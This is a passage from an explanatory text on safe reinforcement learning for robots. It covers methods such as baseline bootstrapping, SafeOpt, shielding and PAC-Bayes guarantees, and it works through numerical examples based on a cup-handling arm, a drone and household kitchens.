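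Most of these methods treat the task as a *Markov decision process*. The robot is in one of finitely many states and picks one of finitely many actions, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A *discount factor* γ makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.95, the robot in effect plans about 1/(1 − γ) = 20 steps ahead.

*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow, 2016) proposes choosing the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the baseline, across all models of the task that are consistent with the data. That improvement cannot be negative, because the baseline is one of the options and its improvement over itself is zero. Finding this policy exactly is NP-hard, so it is practical only for small problems.

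### Counting visits

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) replaced the worst-case search with a simple count. Its algorithm, SPIBB, has five steps.

1. Count how often the records contain each *state–action pair*, meaning a particular action in a particular state.
2. Use the same records to estimate the average reward and the probability of each next state.
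3. If a pair has fewer visits than a limit N∧, keep the baseline's probability for that action.
4. In each state, give all the remaining probability to the action that looks best among those with enough visits.
5. Re-evaluate the actions under the new policy, and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

Suppose the cup arm's baseline grips an upright mug by the handle 50% of the time, by the rim 40% and by the base 10%. In 50 recorded trials, the handle grip succeeded 25 times out of 26, the rim grip 16 out of 19, and the base grip 5 out of 5. An algorithm that picks the grip with the highest observed success rate would always grip the base. With a minimum of 10 visits, SPIBB leaves the base grip at 10% and moves the other 90% to the handle.

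The limit comes from a bound on the errors in the estimated model. Each estimated probability of a next state is slightly wrong, and these errors accumulate over the planning horizon. They may make a new policy look better than it is and the best alternative look worse. If every pair has at least

N∧ = 8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) · ln( 2 · |X| · |A| · 2^|X| / δ )

visits, the best policy in the estimated model loses at most ζ against the baseline, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here |X| is the number of states, |A| is the number of actions, and V is the largest possible size of a return. The factor 2^|X| counts the possible groups of next states, because the bound must hold for the total probability of every group.

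With 25 states, 4 actions, V = 1, γ = 0.95, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first factor is 8/(0.01 × 0.0025) = 320,000 and the logarithm is 25.6. Each state-action pair therefore needs about 8.2 million visits. A robot that made one decision per second and spread its visits evenly would need 26 years to visit all 100 pairs that often.

SPIBB only requires the state-action pairs it changes to reach the limit, since it leaves the others alone. But its theorem has an error term twice as large, which raises the limit to about 33 million visits for each changed pair. The theorem also subtracts the model's predicted improvement from the possible loss, so a policy with a large predicted gain needs somewhat less data.

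*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) reduces this number without changing the algorithm. Its proof replaces each step with many possible results with a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as "Did the mug end up in the first position? If not, in the second?" Because each question has only two answers, the factor 2^|X| disappears, although the proof must cover more questions. A second version replaces the general error bound with one made for two outcomes. The table applies the formulas to tasks with 4 actions and the other values above.

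| Guarantee | Visits per pair, 25 states | Visits per pair, 100 states |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs must reach the limit | 8.2 million | 25 million |
| SPIBB | 33 million | 101 million |
| Two-outcome proof, general error bound | 18 million | 22 million |
| Two-outcome proof, two-outcome error bound | 13 million | 17 million |

The improvement is large for tasks with many states, but Wienhöft and colleagues acknowledge that the required numbers are still infeasible.

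### The limits used in practice

Researchers therefore treat N∧ as a setting to tune. Laroche and colleagues used limits such as 5, 10 and 20, and *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) used 10 as the best compromise. In the 25-state example, a limit of 10 makes the error term in SPIBB's theorem about 181. Returns there cannot exceed 1 in size, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee. Reducing the error term to 1 would require a limit of about 330,000 visits.

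The case for such small limits is therefore experimental. Laroche and colleagues simulated a five-by-five grid in which an agent walks from one corner to the opposite corner, and each move goes in the chosen direction only 75% of the time. The baseline policy's performance was 0.4, and the best possible policy's was 0.6. They repeated the experiment with 100,000 random data sets and calculated the average performance of all the resulting policies and of the worst 1%.

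Ordinary learning from the estimated model improved on the baseline on average but quite often produced a catastrophic policy, even from very large data sets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that one or two lucky records determined their estimated value. With a limit of 20, SPIBB stayed safe even in the worst 1% of runs and came close to the best policy on large data sets. With low limits and only ten recorded trials, it sometimes did slightly worse than the baseline. A version of the held-out method of Thomas and colleagues was also nearly safe, but it didn't come as close to the best policy, even at its best setting, a δ of 0.9.

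Laroche and colleagues also tried a variant that can reduce the probability of a rarely seen action but not increase it. If all five base grips had failed, this variant could drop the base grip, whereas SPIBB would have to keep it at 10%. The variant has no proof of safety, but it was usually both safer and better than SPIBB in their experiments. Its advantage disappeared when the data came from a random policy, so it probably benefited from a baseline that tends to choose good actions. For a robot, these results support SPIBB as a sensible precaution against overconfident learning, but they do not establish any particular δ.

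SPIBB handles long trials better than importance weighting, because for a fixed V its error term grows only in proportion to the planning horizon. But SPIBB needs a finite list of states. Dividing each of an arm's seven joint angles into ten intervals gives 10 million states, and few of them would ever get ten visits.

To get around this, Laroche and colleagues combined SPIBB with a neural network and counted visits to nearby states together. They tested it on a simulated helicopter with nine possible thrust actions, using 10,000 to 30,000 recorded steps. The ordinary network did much worse than the baseline. The SPIBB version improved on the baseline on average and, with limits of 8 or more, also in the worst 10% of runs. The proof does not cover these combined counts, because the same action may have different effects in two nearby states.

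SPIBB also needs the baseline's action probabilities. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves safety bounds when the algorithm estimates these probabilities from the records, again for a finite number of states.

### Adding knowledge of the task

*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) describes an algorithm that needs less data because it pools visits to state-action pairs that share a transition probability. For example, a robot on a slippery floor may have the same chance of slipping wherever it stands. If the user knows that the chance is the same everywhere, the algorithm can use every step on the floor to estimate it. The user does not have to know the probability itself.

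They also remove actions that cannot be part of the best policy. For each state, they compute the return the robot could secure even with the worst possible luck. The algorithm can discard, without any data, any action that would lead to a lower return than this even with the best possible luck. A more precise version of this test was impractical because one solver took six hours to check a single pair and another had not finished after twelve.

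Pooling reduced the data needed by a factor of more than 100 on a grid task and on rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent. Discarding actions gave a similar reduction on two other tasks. The gain on the grid is plausible because most of its 100 pairs follow the same rule for slipping. But with pooling, a wrong estimate affects many pairs at once. On three tasks, some of the worst runs fell below the baseline, and by more than with ordinary SPIBB. Engelen and colleagues point out that these losses were within the admissible loss, but the admissible loss was about 2,895 on a simulated taxi task. Raising the limit from 200 to 1,000 visits reduced the problem in rock-paper-scissors.

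Comparing a policy with the baseline also does not remove dangers that the baseline already accepts. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a *shield*, which removes dangerous actions before the improvement starts. The user specifies the unsafe states, the target states and the possible transitions. The algorithm uses the records to compute an interval for the probability of each transition. It then assumes the worst values in these intervals and removes any action after which the robot could no longer keep the risk of failing to safely reach a target below a limit. The shield also applies to the baseline, so the robot never falls back on a removed action.

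On four simulated tasks, with SPIBB limits of only 3 to 7 visits, shielding improved the average and the worst 1% of runs when data were scarce. With large data sets, the shielded and unshielded methods performed about equally. Shielding helped most in a maze with two moving ghosts, where the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every data set size.

Much of this gain probably comes from the list of unsafe states and the map of possible transitions, which the user gives the algorithm and ordinary SPIBB does not get. In a task with 64 states, 4 actions and three possible results per action, seven visits to a state-action pair give a margin of 0.83 on either side of each estimated probability at the confidence level in these experiments. That interval excludes almost no possible values, and narrowing the margin to 0.1 would take about 480 visits. With only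 seven visits, the shield has to rely mainly on the information from the user.

The shield also checks each action without counting the risks the robot has already taken, so the total risk over a trial can exceed the limit. In the experiments, when no action met the limit, the shield allowed the least risky actions.

### Learning on the robot

An algorithm that learns on the robot has to run a policy to find out how good it is. If a new setting makes a drone unstable, the drone crashes during the trial, and rejecting the setting afterwards does not repair it. The guarantee must therefore cover every policy the robot tries. Writing π₁, π₂ and so on for these policies, the user wants

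Pr( ρ(πₙ) < ρ− for at least one n ) ≤ δ.

Limiting the size of each policy change does not by itself guarantee performance. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a widely used learning algorithm, limits how much the action probabilities may change in one update. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019) reviews methods that guarantee an improvement at each update and concludes that TRPO, although efficient, "cannot be considered safe".

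### Limiting the damage

In *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017) train a policy in simulation and then continue training it on a real arm. They start with a low limit on the motor torques, so that the robot's early mistakes are gentle, and raise the limit as the policy proves reliable.

The method defines unsafe behaviour with a rule, such as a maximum tilt for a cup. It assumes that damage can occur only when the robot breaks this rule, and that the worst damage is proportional to the torque limit T. If the robot breaks the rule in a fraction p of time steps, the expected damage is then at most pT, in suitable units. To keep this below a chosen limit D, the algorithm sets T = D/p′, where p′ is a cautious prediction of p for the next round of trials.

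The prediction adds two amounts to the observed p. The first is the probability that the policy outputs a torque at or beyond the current limit, since a higher limit would change only these torques. The second is the largest share of the action probabilities that the next policy update could move. Held and colleagues used TRPO with a limit on each update that puts this share at about 12.6%. For both amounts, they assume every changed action is unsafe.

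Suppose D is 0.5, the arm breaks the rule in 10% of time steps, and it commands too much torque in another 5%. The prediction is 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.126 = 0.276, so the new torque limit is 1.8 newton-metres. Using only the observed 10% would have given a limit of 5 newton-metres.

Held and colleagues first tested this on a simulated PR2, a two-armed research robot, which had to swirl a cup without tilting it. The test simulation used masses and damping 10 to 100 times lower than those in training. The adaptive limit kept the average damage below D, whereas a fixed limit of 3 newton-metres caused a lot of damage in the early rounds. Leaving out either part of the prediction pushed the damage above D.

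In tests with a cup full of almonds, a real PR2 robot spilled an average of 7.8 in about eight minutes, compared with 18.2 without torque limits. This average comes from five repetitions. In three separate runs, the estimated damage stayed below the limit.

This method limits an expectation and has no δ. It estimates p from as few as five trials per round, with no margin for sampling error, and in some simulated runs with small batches the measured damage exceeded the limit. The prediction also assumes that the robot will visit roughly the same states after an update, but a small change early in a trial can lead to quite different ones. The theory requires a starting torque below D, so that the limit holds in the first round even if the robot breaks the rule at every time step. On the real arm, friction forced Held and colleagues to start at 1.8 newton-metres with D at 1.3, so the limit held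 in that round only if the arm broke the rule in at most 72% of time steps.

### SafeOpt

When a controller has only a few settings, an algorithm can model performance directly as a function of them. SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts an unknown function from a few noisy measurements. For each combination of settings a, the model gives an expected performance μ(a) and a standard deviation σ(a), which is small near combinations the robot has tried and large far from them. A function called the *kernel* determines how similar the performance of two combinations should be, and so how quickly σ grows with distance.

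Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, used a modified version on a real drone. The method starts from a setting known to be safe and repeats these steps.

1. Compute the interval μ(a) ± β·σ(a) for every setting, where β controls the width.
2. Call a setting safe if the lower end of its interval is at or above the threshold.
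3. Among the safe settings, find the *maximizers*, which could turn out to be the best, and the *expanders*, where a good result would prove further settings safe.
4. Run the maximizer or expander with the widest interval, and update the model.

Suppose the cup arm's only setting is its grip force, and the threshold is a success rate of 0.9. At 10 newtons, the estimate is 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.01, so with β = 2 the lower end of the confidence interval is 0.93. At 11 newtons, the estimate is 0.94 with a standard deviation of 0.018, so the lower end is 0.904. At 12 newtons, the estimate is 0.93 with a standard deviation of 0.03, so the lower end is 0.87. The arm may therefore try 11 newtons but not 12. A good result at 11 newtons would narrow the interval at 12 and might bring 12 into the safe set. The safe set can only grow outward from the starting point, so SafeOpt may never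 reach a better setting on the far side of a bad region.

The drone, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, had to move one metre sideways within a five-second test. The algorithm adjusted two numbers in the drone's position controller, choosing from 10,000 combinations, some of which were certain to cause a crash. The threshold had to be slightly below the initial controller's performance, because otherwise no neighbouring setting could count as safe. After 30 flights, the algorithm had found a controller with a fast, smooth response without trying any setting that fell below the threshold. According to Berkenkamp and colleagues, an ordinary optimizer would have started with the setting it knew least about, which makes the drone unstable.

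### How wide should the intervals be?

The drone experiment used β = 2. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) object that practical versions of SafeOpt replace the proven interval width with a guess like this one, and so lose the guarantee.

Even if the Gaussian process describes the drone perfectly, a β of 2 is too small for a strict guarantee over many flights. A setting at the edge of the safe set has a 2.3% chance of being below the threshold. If all 30 flights used such settings, the chance of at least one being below the threshold could be as high as 68%. Keeping that limit below 5% would require a β of about 2.9. Most flights were probably not so close to the edge, but we can't tell how often the whole procedure fails from one sequence of 30 flights without a failure.

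The larger problem is that the model may be wrong. The proofs behind SafeOpt treat the performance function as fixed rather than random, and assume a known bound on its *norm*, a number that measures how large and irregular the function is by the standards of the chosen kernel. The larger this bound, the wider the proven confidence intervals. Engineers have no obvious way to work out the bound for a drone. If they guess too low, the intervals are too narrow, and the algorithm may run unsafe settings while reporting high confidence.

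Berkenkamp and colleagues recommend choosing a cautious kernel, which assumes that performance may change quickly between neighbouring settings. They acknowledge that this requires more flights. A cautious kernel makes an error less likely, but the user still does not know what value of δ it achieves.

Fiedler and colleagues propose basing safety instead on a *Lipschitz constant*, the fastest rate at which performance can change as the settings change. If the cup arm's success rate can change by at most 0.02 per newton and is at least 0.93 at 10 newtons, it must be at least 0.91 at 11. The Gaussian process then only determines which safe setting to try next, so a poor model wastes trials but does not make them unsafe. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) addresses the same problem for control engineers.

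The original SafeOpt also used a Lipschitz constant, as does the proof in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016). The drone version left it out because it was one more number to tune. The proposal is an improvement because an engineer is more likely to have a sound estimate of a maximum rate of change than of a norm. But it still replaces one assumption with another, and when a controller suddenly becomes unstable, its performance can change faster than any rate that seemed reasonable beforehand.

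### Conformal policy control

*Conformal* methods need no model of the performance function. In the basic argument, a policy has failed k times in n trials, and the user runs it once more only if (k + 1)/(n + 1) is at most α. If this extra trial fails, there are k + 1 failures among n + 1 trials, a share of at most α. When the trials are i.i.d., each is equally likely to be the last, so the probability that the robot runs the extra trial and fails is at most α.

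Conformal policy control, a method from 2026, uses an accepted policy to regulate a new policy that the robot has never run. Data from the accepted policy's trials determine how far the robot may follow the new one, given the risk the user will tolerate.

For the cup arm, we can think of the regulator as a cap on the importance weights. If the robot grips the handle half the time under the accepted policy and the cap is 1.2, it may grip the handle at most 60% of the time under the new one. A higher cap lets the new policy differ more from the accepted policy, but it also lets each failure in the old records count for more. Under any cap, the new policy can't include an action that the accepted policy never takes.

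The resulting guarantee limits the expected risk, averaged over both the next trial and the data sets the user might have collected. It is weaker than a 1 − δ guarantee for the returned policy but requires less data. With α = 0.05, the basic argument requires 19 trials without a failure, while the Clopper–Pearson method requires 59 to give 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 5%.

Suppose 1,000 workshops use a method that limits the expected failure rate to 5%. In 900 of them the arm never drops a cup, and in the other 100 it drops half of them. The average failure rate is 5%, which is within the limit. But a tenth of the workshops have a policy far below the required success rate of 0.9, twice as many as δ = 0.05 allows. By Markov's inequality, limiting the expected failure rate to 0.5% would ensure that at most 5% of workshops have a policy that fails more than 10% of the time.

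Limiting the expected risk makes sense for a company that runs thousands of arms and cares about the total number of broken cups. A workshop that will run one arm with the same policy all year has more reason to want the 1 − δ guarantee.

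## Guarantees for environments the robot has not seen

The workshops discussed so far use their arms where they collected the data. A company that sells the cup arm to households can test it in some kitchens, but its customers will use it in others, with different counters, shelves and lighting. The company needs a guarantee that covers kitchens not in its data.

The definition of the guarantee stays the same, but the random sample is now a set of kitchens, and ρ(π) is the average return over new kitchens and the trials in them. The company does not need to know the distribution of kitchens, as long as it draws its test kitchens independently from the same distribution as its customers' kitchens. A guarantee based on home kitchens would therefore not cover restaurant kitchens.

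### Why one kitchen is not enough

Suppose the arm succeeds 98% of the time in kitchens with matt counters, but only 50% of the time in kitchens with glass counters, which confuse its depth camera. Four kitchens in five have matt counters and the rest have glass, so the arm's success rate over all kitchens is 88.4%. The company runs 1,000 trials in one kitchen with a matt counter, and 980 succeed, which gives a Clopper–Pearson lower bound of 97.1% at 95% confidence. This bound is valid for that kitchen, but it is almost nine percentage points above the success rate over all kitchens. More trials in the same kitchen would only bring the bound closer to 98%.

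The company has tested in only one kitchen, so its sample size for a claim about kitchens in general is one. Hoeffding's margin for n = 1 is 1.22, which is wider than the range of returns. If the company picked one kitchen at random and ran 1,000 trials there, its estimate would have a standard deviation of about 0.19, nearly all of it due to the choice of kitchen. If it ran one trial in each of 1,000 kitchens instead, the standard deviation would be 0.01.

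*PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) uses *environment* to mean anything outside the robot that affects the result, such as a field of obstacles, gusts of wind or an object to grasp. A company that tests 1,000 different mugs in one kitchen therefore has a sample of 1,000 for a claim about new mugs, but only one for a claim about new kitchens.

### PAC-Bayes control

*PAC-Bayes* ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bounds come from machine learning, where they give an upper limit on a classifier's error on new examples. Majumdar and colleagues apply them to robots by treating each environment as one example. They measure cost, which is 1 minus the return, so the result is an upper bound on cost. The method has four steps.

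1. Choose a *prior* P₀, a probability distribution over policies, before seeing the training environments.
2. Collect N training environments.
3. Choose a *posterior* P, another distribution over policies, that has a low cost in the training environments and is not too far from the prior.
4. Compute an upper bound on the posterior's average cost in new environments.

Despite its name, the posterior does not have to come from Bayes' rule. Write Ĉ(P) for its average cost in the training environments and C(P) for its true average cost in new ones. With probability at least 1 − δ,

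C(P) ≤ Ĉ(P) + √( [ KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ) ] / (2N) ).

The square root is a penalty that grows with the distance between the two distributions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With 1,000 training environments, a distance of 10 and δ = 0.01, the logarithm is 8.75 and the penalty is √(18.75/2,000), or about 0.097. If the training cost is 0.08, the true cost is at most 0.177 with 99% confidence. The penalty would be 0.066 at a distance of 0 and 0.233 at a distance of 100.

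With a uniform prior over 50 policies, a posterior that always picks the same policy has a distance of ln 50, or 3.9, from the prior. For a neural network with a normally distributed prior on each weight, moving the mean of one weight by one standard deviation adds 0.5 to the distance. A distance of 10 therefore allows the means of 20 weights to move by that much.

The user can return the posterior if the bound shows that its performance reaches the threshold, and report "no solution found" otherwise. The guarantee is exact, but it covers a robot that draws a policy at random from the posterior for each new environment. Because it averages over policies as well as environments, an individual customer could get a bad policy. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that a single fixed policy may be preferable where safety is critical.

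### Why the method needs no held-out set

The held-out test uses new data to guard against candidates that scored well by chance. The PAC-Bayes bound instead holds for every posterior at once, including the one the search picks. Its proof measures the gap between a policy's training cost and true cost with another Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two costs are equal.

1. Take one policy fixed in advance. Over random sets of N environments, the average of exp(N × gap) is at most 2√N, as Andreas Maurer showed in 2004.
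2. The same limit holds for a policy drawn from the prior, because the prior does not depend on the environments. By Markov's inequality, the prior's average of exp(N × gap) is therefore at most 2√N/δ, with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. For any posterior, the average of N × gap is at most KL(P‖P₀) plus the logarithm of the prior's average from step 2. This is a mathematical fact about distributions, so it adds no further chance of error.

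The average gap is therefore at most [KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)]/N simultaneously for all posteriors. The gap is always at least twice the square of the difference between the costs, which gives the square-root formula. Solving for the true cost numerically, without this simplification, gives a tighter bound (0.143 instead of 0.177 in the example). Majumdar and colleagues use the square-root formula to search for a posterior and report the tighter bound.

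Step 2 fails if the prior depends on the training environments. If this dependence were allowed, a company could train on 1,000 kitchens, call the result its prior, and claim a distance of 0. The prior may use anything else, including physics, an engineer's experience or data from other kitchens. A bad prior loosens the bound because it puts the good policies far away, but the bound still holds.

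The method also works when a policy's results vary within one environment, for example because of sensor noise. It draws the noise at random along with the policy. The noise has the same distribution under the prior and the posterior, so it does not add to the distance between them.

### Navigation and grasping

Majumdar and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot that drove at 2.5 metres per second among 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders. A trial scored 1 if the robot hit something within five seconds and 0 otherwise. The robot chose from 50 steering rules that differed in how strongly they turned it away from nearby obstacles, and the prior gave each rule the same probability. In a second version, the method adjusted ten continuous parameters of the steering rule.

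In the second task, a simulated arm had to grasp an object on a table. A neural network used a depth image of the object to choose where to grasp it and at what angle. The objects came from ShapeNet, a large database of 3D models, and a grasp succeeded if it lifted the object more than two centimetres.

The third robot was a real drone, a Parrot Swing, which flew at two metres per second around cylinders in a netted area. Majumdar and colleagues chose its policies in simulation. The drone had no obstacle sensor, so a motion-capture system tracked it and the obstacles, and a computer calculated what a depth sensor would have measured.

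The guarantees in the table have 99% confidence.

| Task | Training environments | Guaranteed success rate | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, 50 policies | 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| Wheeled robot, 50 policies | 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
| Wheeled robot, 50 policies | 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |
| Wheeled robot, continuous settings | 100 | 77.6% | 92.5% |
| Grasping | 2,000 | 70.6% | 82.0% |
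| Drone | 1,000 | 88.6% | 90% (18 of 20 real flights) |

The measured rates for the wheeled robot come from 100,000 new simulated environments, and the rate for grasping from 1,000 new simulated objects. With 50 policies, more training environments raised the guarantee by eight percentage points but hardly changed how well the robot drove. The 82.2% guarantee from 100 environments also benefited from luck, because the formula gives that figure only if the robot collided in fewer than 5% of its training environments, and its true collision rate was almost 9%.

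The grasping guarantee is much looser, partly because nobody can calculate the network's average cost over the posterior exactly. Majumdar and colleagues estimated it from 1,000 random draws of the network's weights and added a margin for the error. If the failure rate on the training objects was also about 18%, this margin alone loosened the guarantee by about five percentage points. More computing time would have reduced the margin.

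The network had a success rate of 82% on new objects when trained with the penalty and 78% when trained without it. The penalty may therefore have reduced overfitting, although this compares only two trained networks.

The drone succeeded in 18 of 20 flights, which is consistent with its 88.6% guarantee, but 20 flights are too few to confirm it. Those flights alone give a Clopper–Pearson lower bound of only 71.7% on the success rate, at 95% confidence. The guarantee covers only simulated flights.

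### Learning the prior from demonstrations

The priors in these experiments were simple, and Majumdar and colleagues suggested that better ones could tighten the bounds. In *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, Ren, Veer and Majumdar (2020) learn the prior from human demonstrations. An expert controls a simulated robot, for example to grasp mugs at various points along the rim. A neural network learns to reproduce this behaviour from the robot's observations and a short list of random numbers, z. Different values of z produce different grasps, so the distribution of z defines a distribution over policies.

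That distribution is the prior. The method then freezes the network and adjusts only the mean and spread of z on a new set of training environments, which concentrates the policies on grasps that work. Because the network's weights stay fixed, a large network does not increase the distance in the bound. The demonstrations can come from a different distribution of environments because they affect only the prior.

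Ren and colleagues tested the method in simulation on grasping mugs, pushing boxes and navigating homes, and on a real arm for the first two tasks. They report significantly stronger guarantees than earlier PAC-Bayes work that chose the prior by simple rules or trained it from scratch. But this approach also divides the data, because the environments used to build the prior cannot be reused to compute the bound.

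### Testing on held-out environments

*High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) presents several classes of algorithms with probabilistic guarantees for new environments, under various definitions of safety. The basic approach is the held-out safety test, applied to whole environments instead of individual trials. For example, all the data from one kitchen must be used either for training or for the test, but not both. Otherwise, a policy that adapted to that kitchen's glass counter during training would score higher on the test because of it.

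Any of the bounds for a fixed policy works for the average over kitchens. If the company runs one pass-or-fail trial per kitchen, it can use Clopper–Pearson. If it runs several, it can treat each kitchen's average as a single graded return. The sample size is then the number of kitchens, however many trials the company runs.

A held-out test often gives a tighter bound than PAC-Bayes. Suppose the company has 1,000 environments, tests its candidate in 800 of them and sees 70 failures, a rate of 8.75%. At 99% confidence, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the failure rate is 11.4%. With the same observed failure rate in all 1,000 environments, the tighter form of the PAC-Bayes bound is 13.0% at a distance of 0 and 15.2% at a distance of 10.

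The grasping results are similar. If the 1,000 new objects had served as a held-out test, the 820 successes would have given a lower bound of 0.79 at 99% confidence, compared with the PAC-Bayes guarantee of 0.706. But the test would have needed 1,000 objects beyond the 2,000 used for training.

PAC-Bayes can use every environment for learning, whereas the split in the example leaves only 200 for the search. This advantage matters if a policy needs many environments to learn well. The wheeled robot did not need many, since its success rate was about the same with 100 training environments as with 10,000.

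PAC-Bayes also requires testing policies from the whole posterior in every training environment, which means 50,000 trials for 50 steering rules and 1,000 environments. These take about eight minutes in a simulator that runs each trial in a hundredth of a second, but they would be impractical on hardware. A held-out test only needs to run the candidate policy once in each test environment. Its guarantee also covers a single fixed policy, which is easier to justify to users than a random one. PAC-Bayes is therefore most attractive when the robot has a fast, accurate simulator and so few environments that holding some back would noticeably harm learning.

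### Few trials in few environments

An average can hide large differences between kitchens. The cup arm with the glass-counter problem has an average success rate of 88.4%, but it reaches 90% in 80% of kitchens. An arm that succeeded 88.4% of the time in every kitchen would have the same average without reaching 90% in any of them. A company may therefore prefer to guarantee the share of kitchens in which the arm's success rate reaches a threshold B.

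If the company knew the arm's true success rate in each held-out kitchen, it could count the kitchens that reach the threshold and apply Clopper–Pearson. But trials give only an estimate of each rate. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the analysis of Kostas and colleagues assumes these rates are known exactly. Their own method accounts for the uncertainty within and between environments. They call each environment a *task*, because it may also have its own goal.

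1. Draw n tasks at random and run the fixed policy m times in each.
2. For each task, compute a lower confidence bound on the policy's performance, with error probability β.
3. Count the tasks whose lower bound is below B. Call this number k.
4. Solve the equation below for ε. With confidence 1 − δ, the policy reaches B in at least a share 1 − ε of all tasks.

Pr( Bin(n − k, 1 − β) ≥ K ) − ( 1 − δ/(n + 1) ) = Pr( Bin(n, ε) ≤ n − K )

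Bin(n, p) is the number of successes in n independent attempts that each succeed with probability p. The left side accounts for errors in the individual lower bounds and the right side for randomness in which tasks were drawn. K is the number of passing tasks whose lower bounds must be correct. With many tasks, a few of the bounds may well be wrong, so requiring all of them to be correct can leave no solution. The method tries every K and keeps the smallest ε. Dividing δ by n + 1 is a Bonferroni correction for choosing K this way.

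Suppose all 200 sampled tasks pass, with β = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01. The equation has no solution for K = 200 or 199. For K = 198, ε is 0.0715, so the method can certify that the policy reaches the threshold in at least 92.8% of tasks. At the same settings, it can certify at most 88% with 100 sampled tasks and 80% with 50.

More trials per task cannot raise these limits, but they allow a higher success-rate threshold. At β = 0.0001, ten successes in ten trials give a lower bound of 0.40 on the success rate, while 100 out of 100 give 0.91 and 1,000 out of 1,000 give 0.99. A company that wants to guarantee a success rate of 0.9 in most kitchens therefore needs at least 88 trials in each of them, even if the arm never fails.

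A simpler calculation gives higher shares. A task whose true performance is below B passes with probability at most β, so the probability that a random task passes can exceed the share of good tasks by at most β. The user can apply Clopper–Pearson to the number of passes and subtract β. At 99% confidence, this gives 97.7% for 200 passes out of 200 and 91.2% for 50 out of 50. The calculation is valid, but its guarantee is weaker than the data support.

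Schnitzer and colleagues tested their method on four simulated problems, with β = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01.

- **BridgeWorld** is a grid in which an agent crosses one of two slippery bridges. The chance of slipping varies between tasks. The method used 200 tasks with 1,000 trials each and correctly certified a higher level of safety for the policy that took the less slippery bridge.
- **Cheetah** and **Walker** are simulated running and walking robots whose mass and size vary between tasks, from about 0.37 to 2.7 times the normal values. These tasks have graded returns, so the method used empirical Bernstein bounds.
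- **Zones** has a robot that must visit coloured areas in a given order while avoiding others. Each task is a different set of instructions.

For the last three problems, Schnitzer and colleagues used from 50 tasks with 100 trials each to 200 tasks with 1,000 trials each. They compared the certified shares with estimates from ten million trials per problem. The certified shares were below these estimates in every case, and they describe the two as close. But each setting had only ten repetitions, which is too few to check an error rate of 1%.

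They also compared their method with an earlier one that builds a model of each task from the recorded transitions. On BridgeWorld, the new bounds were consistently tighter with the same data. On a larger grid, the model-based bounds became much looser because the earlier method divides its error probability among more transitions. The new bounds barely changed, since they use only the results of trials and do not depend on how many states the robot can be in.

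A guarantee about the share of tasks suits a robot that will stay in one place for a long time. For example, a household that buys a cup arm cares about its success rate over months in the same kitchen. If a robot gets only one attempt in each new place, the relevant quantity is the probability that the attempt succeeds, averaged over places. The company can bound this probability by running one trial in each of many kitchens, without knowing the arm's long-run success rate in any of them.

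## Guarantees when the reward is inferred from demonstrations

Every bound so far is computed from a list of returns. When nobody has written down a reward, there are no returns to average. Suppose the owner of a robot arm teaches it to shelve cups by guiding its gripper through the task. She wants the arm to work quickly and stay clear of her wine glasses, but she has never decided how many seconds of delay extra distance from the glasses is worth.

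*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used it to find policies that perform nearly as well as an expert, measured by the expert's own unknown reward. They give driving as an example of a task where it is hard to specify how to trade off different goals.

A guarantee for such a robot limits its *policy loss*,

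loss(π) = V*(R*) − V^π(R*).

Here R* is the demonstrator's reward, V^π(R*) is the expected return of policy π under that reward, and V*(R*) is the highest expected return any policy can achieve under it. The user now sets a maximum acceptable loss instead of a minimum acceptable performance.

The loss has no natural scale, because doubling every reward doubles the loss without changing which policy is best. Researchers therefore fix the overall size of the reward. A harder problem is that infinitely many rewards can explain the same behaviour. If the owner always steers around the glasses, she may dislike the risk slightly or intensely, and the loss of a policy that passes over them depends on how much she dislikes it.

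### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k known *features*, such as whether the gripper is above the glasses. The weights are unknown. A policy's expected return is then the same weighted sum of its *feature counts*, which are the expected totals of each feature over a trial, with later steps discounted by γ. If the robot's feature counts match the demonstrator's, their expected returns match too, whatever the weights are.

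The robot has to estimate the demonstrator's counts from m demonstrations. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to every feature shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the robot can get within ε of the demonstrator's performance if

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ).

In 2008, Umar Syed and Robert Schapire replaced the leading factor 2k with 18, which helps when there are more than nine features. Both guarantees are exact and hold for every reward of this form. They bound the robot's performance relative to the demonstrator's, so they limit the policy loss only if the demonstrator is optimal.

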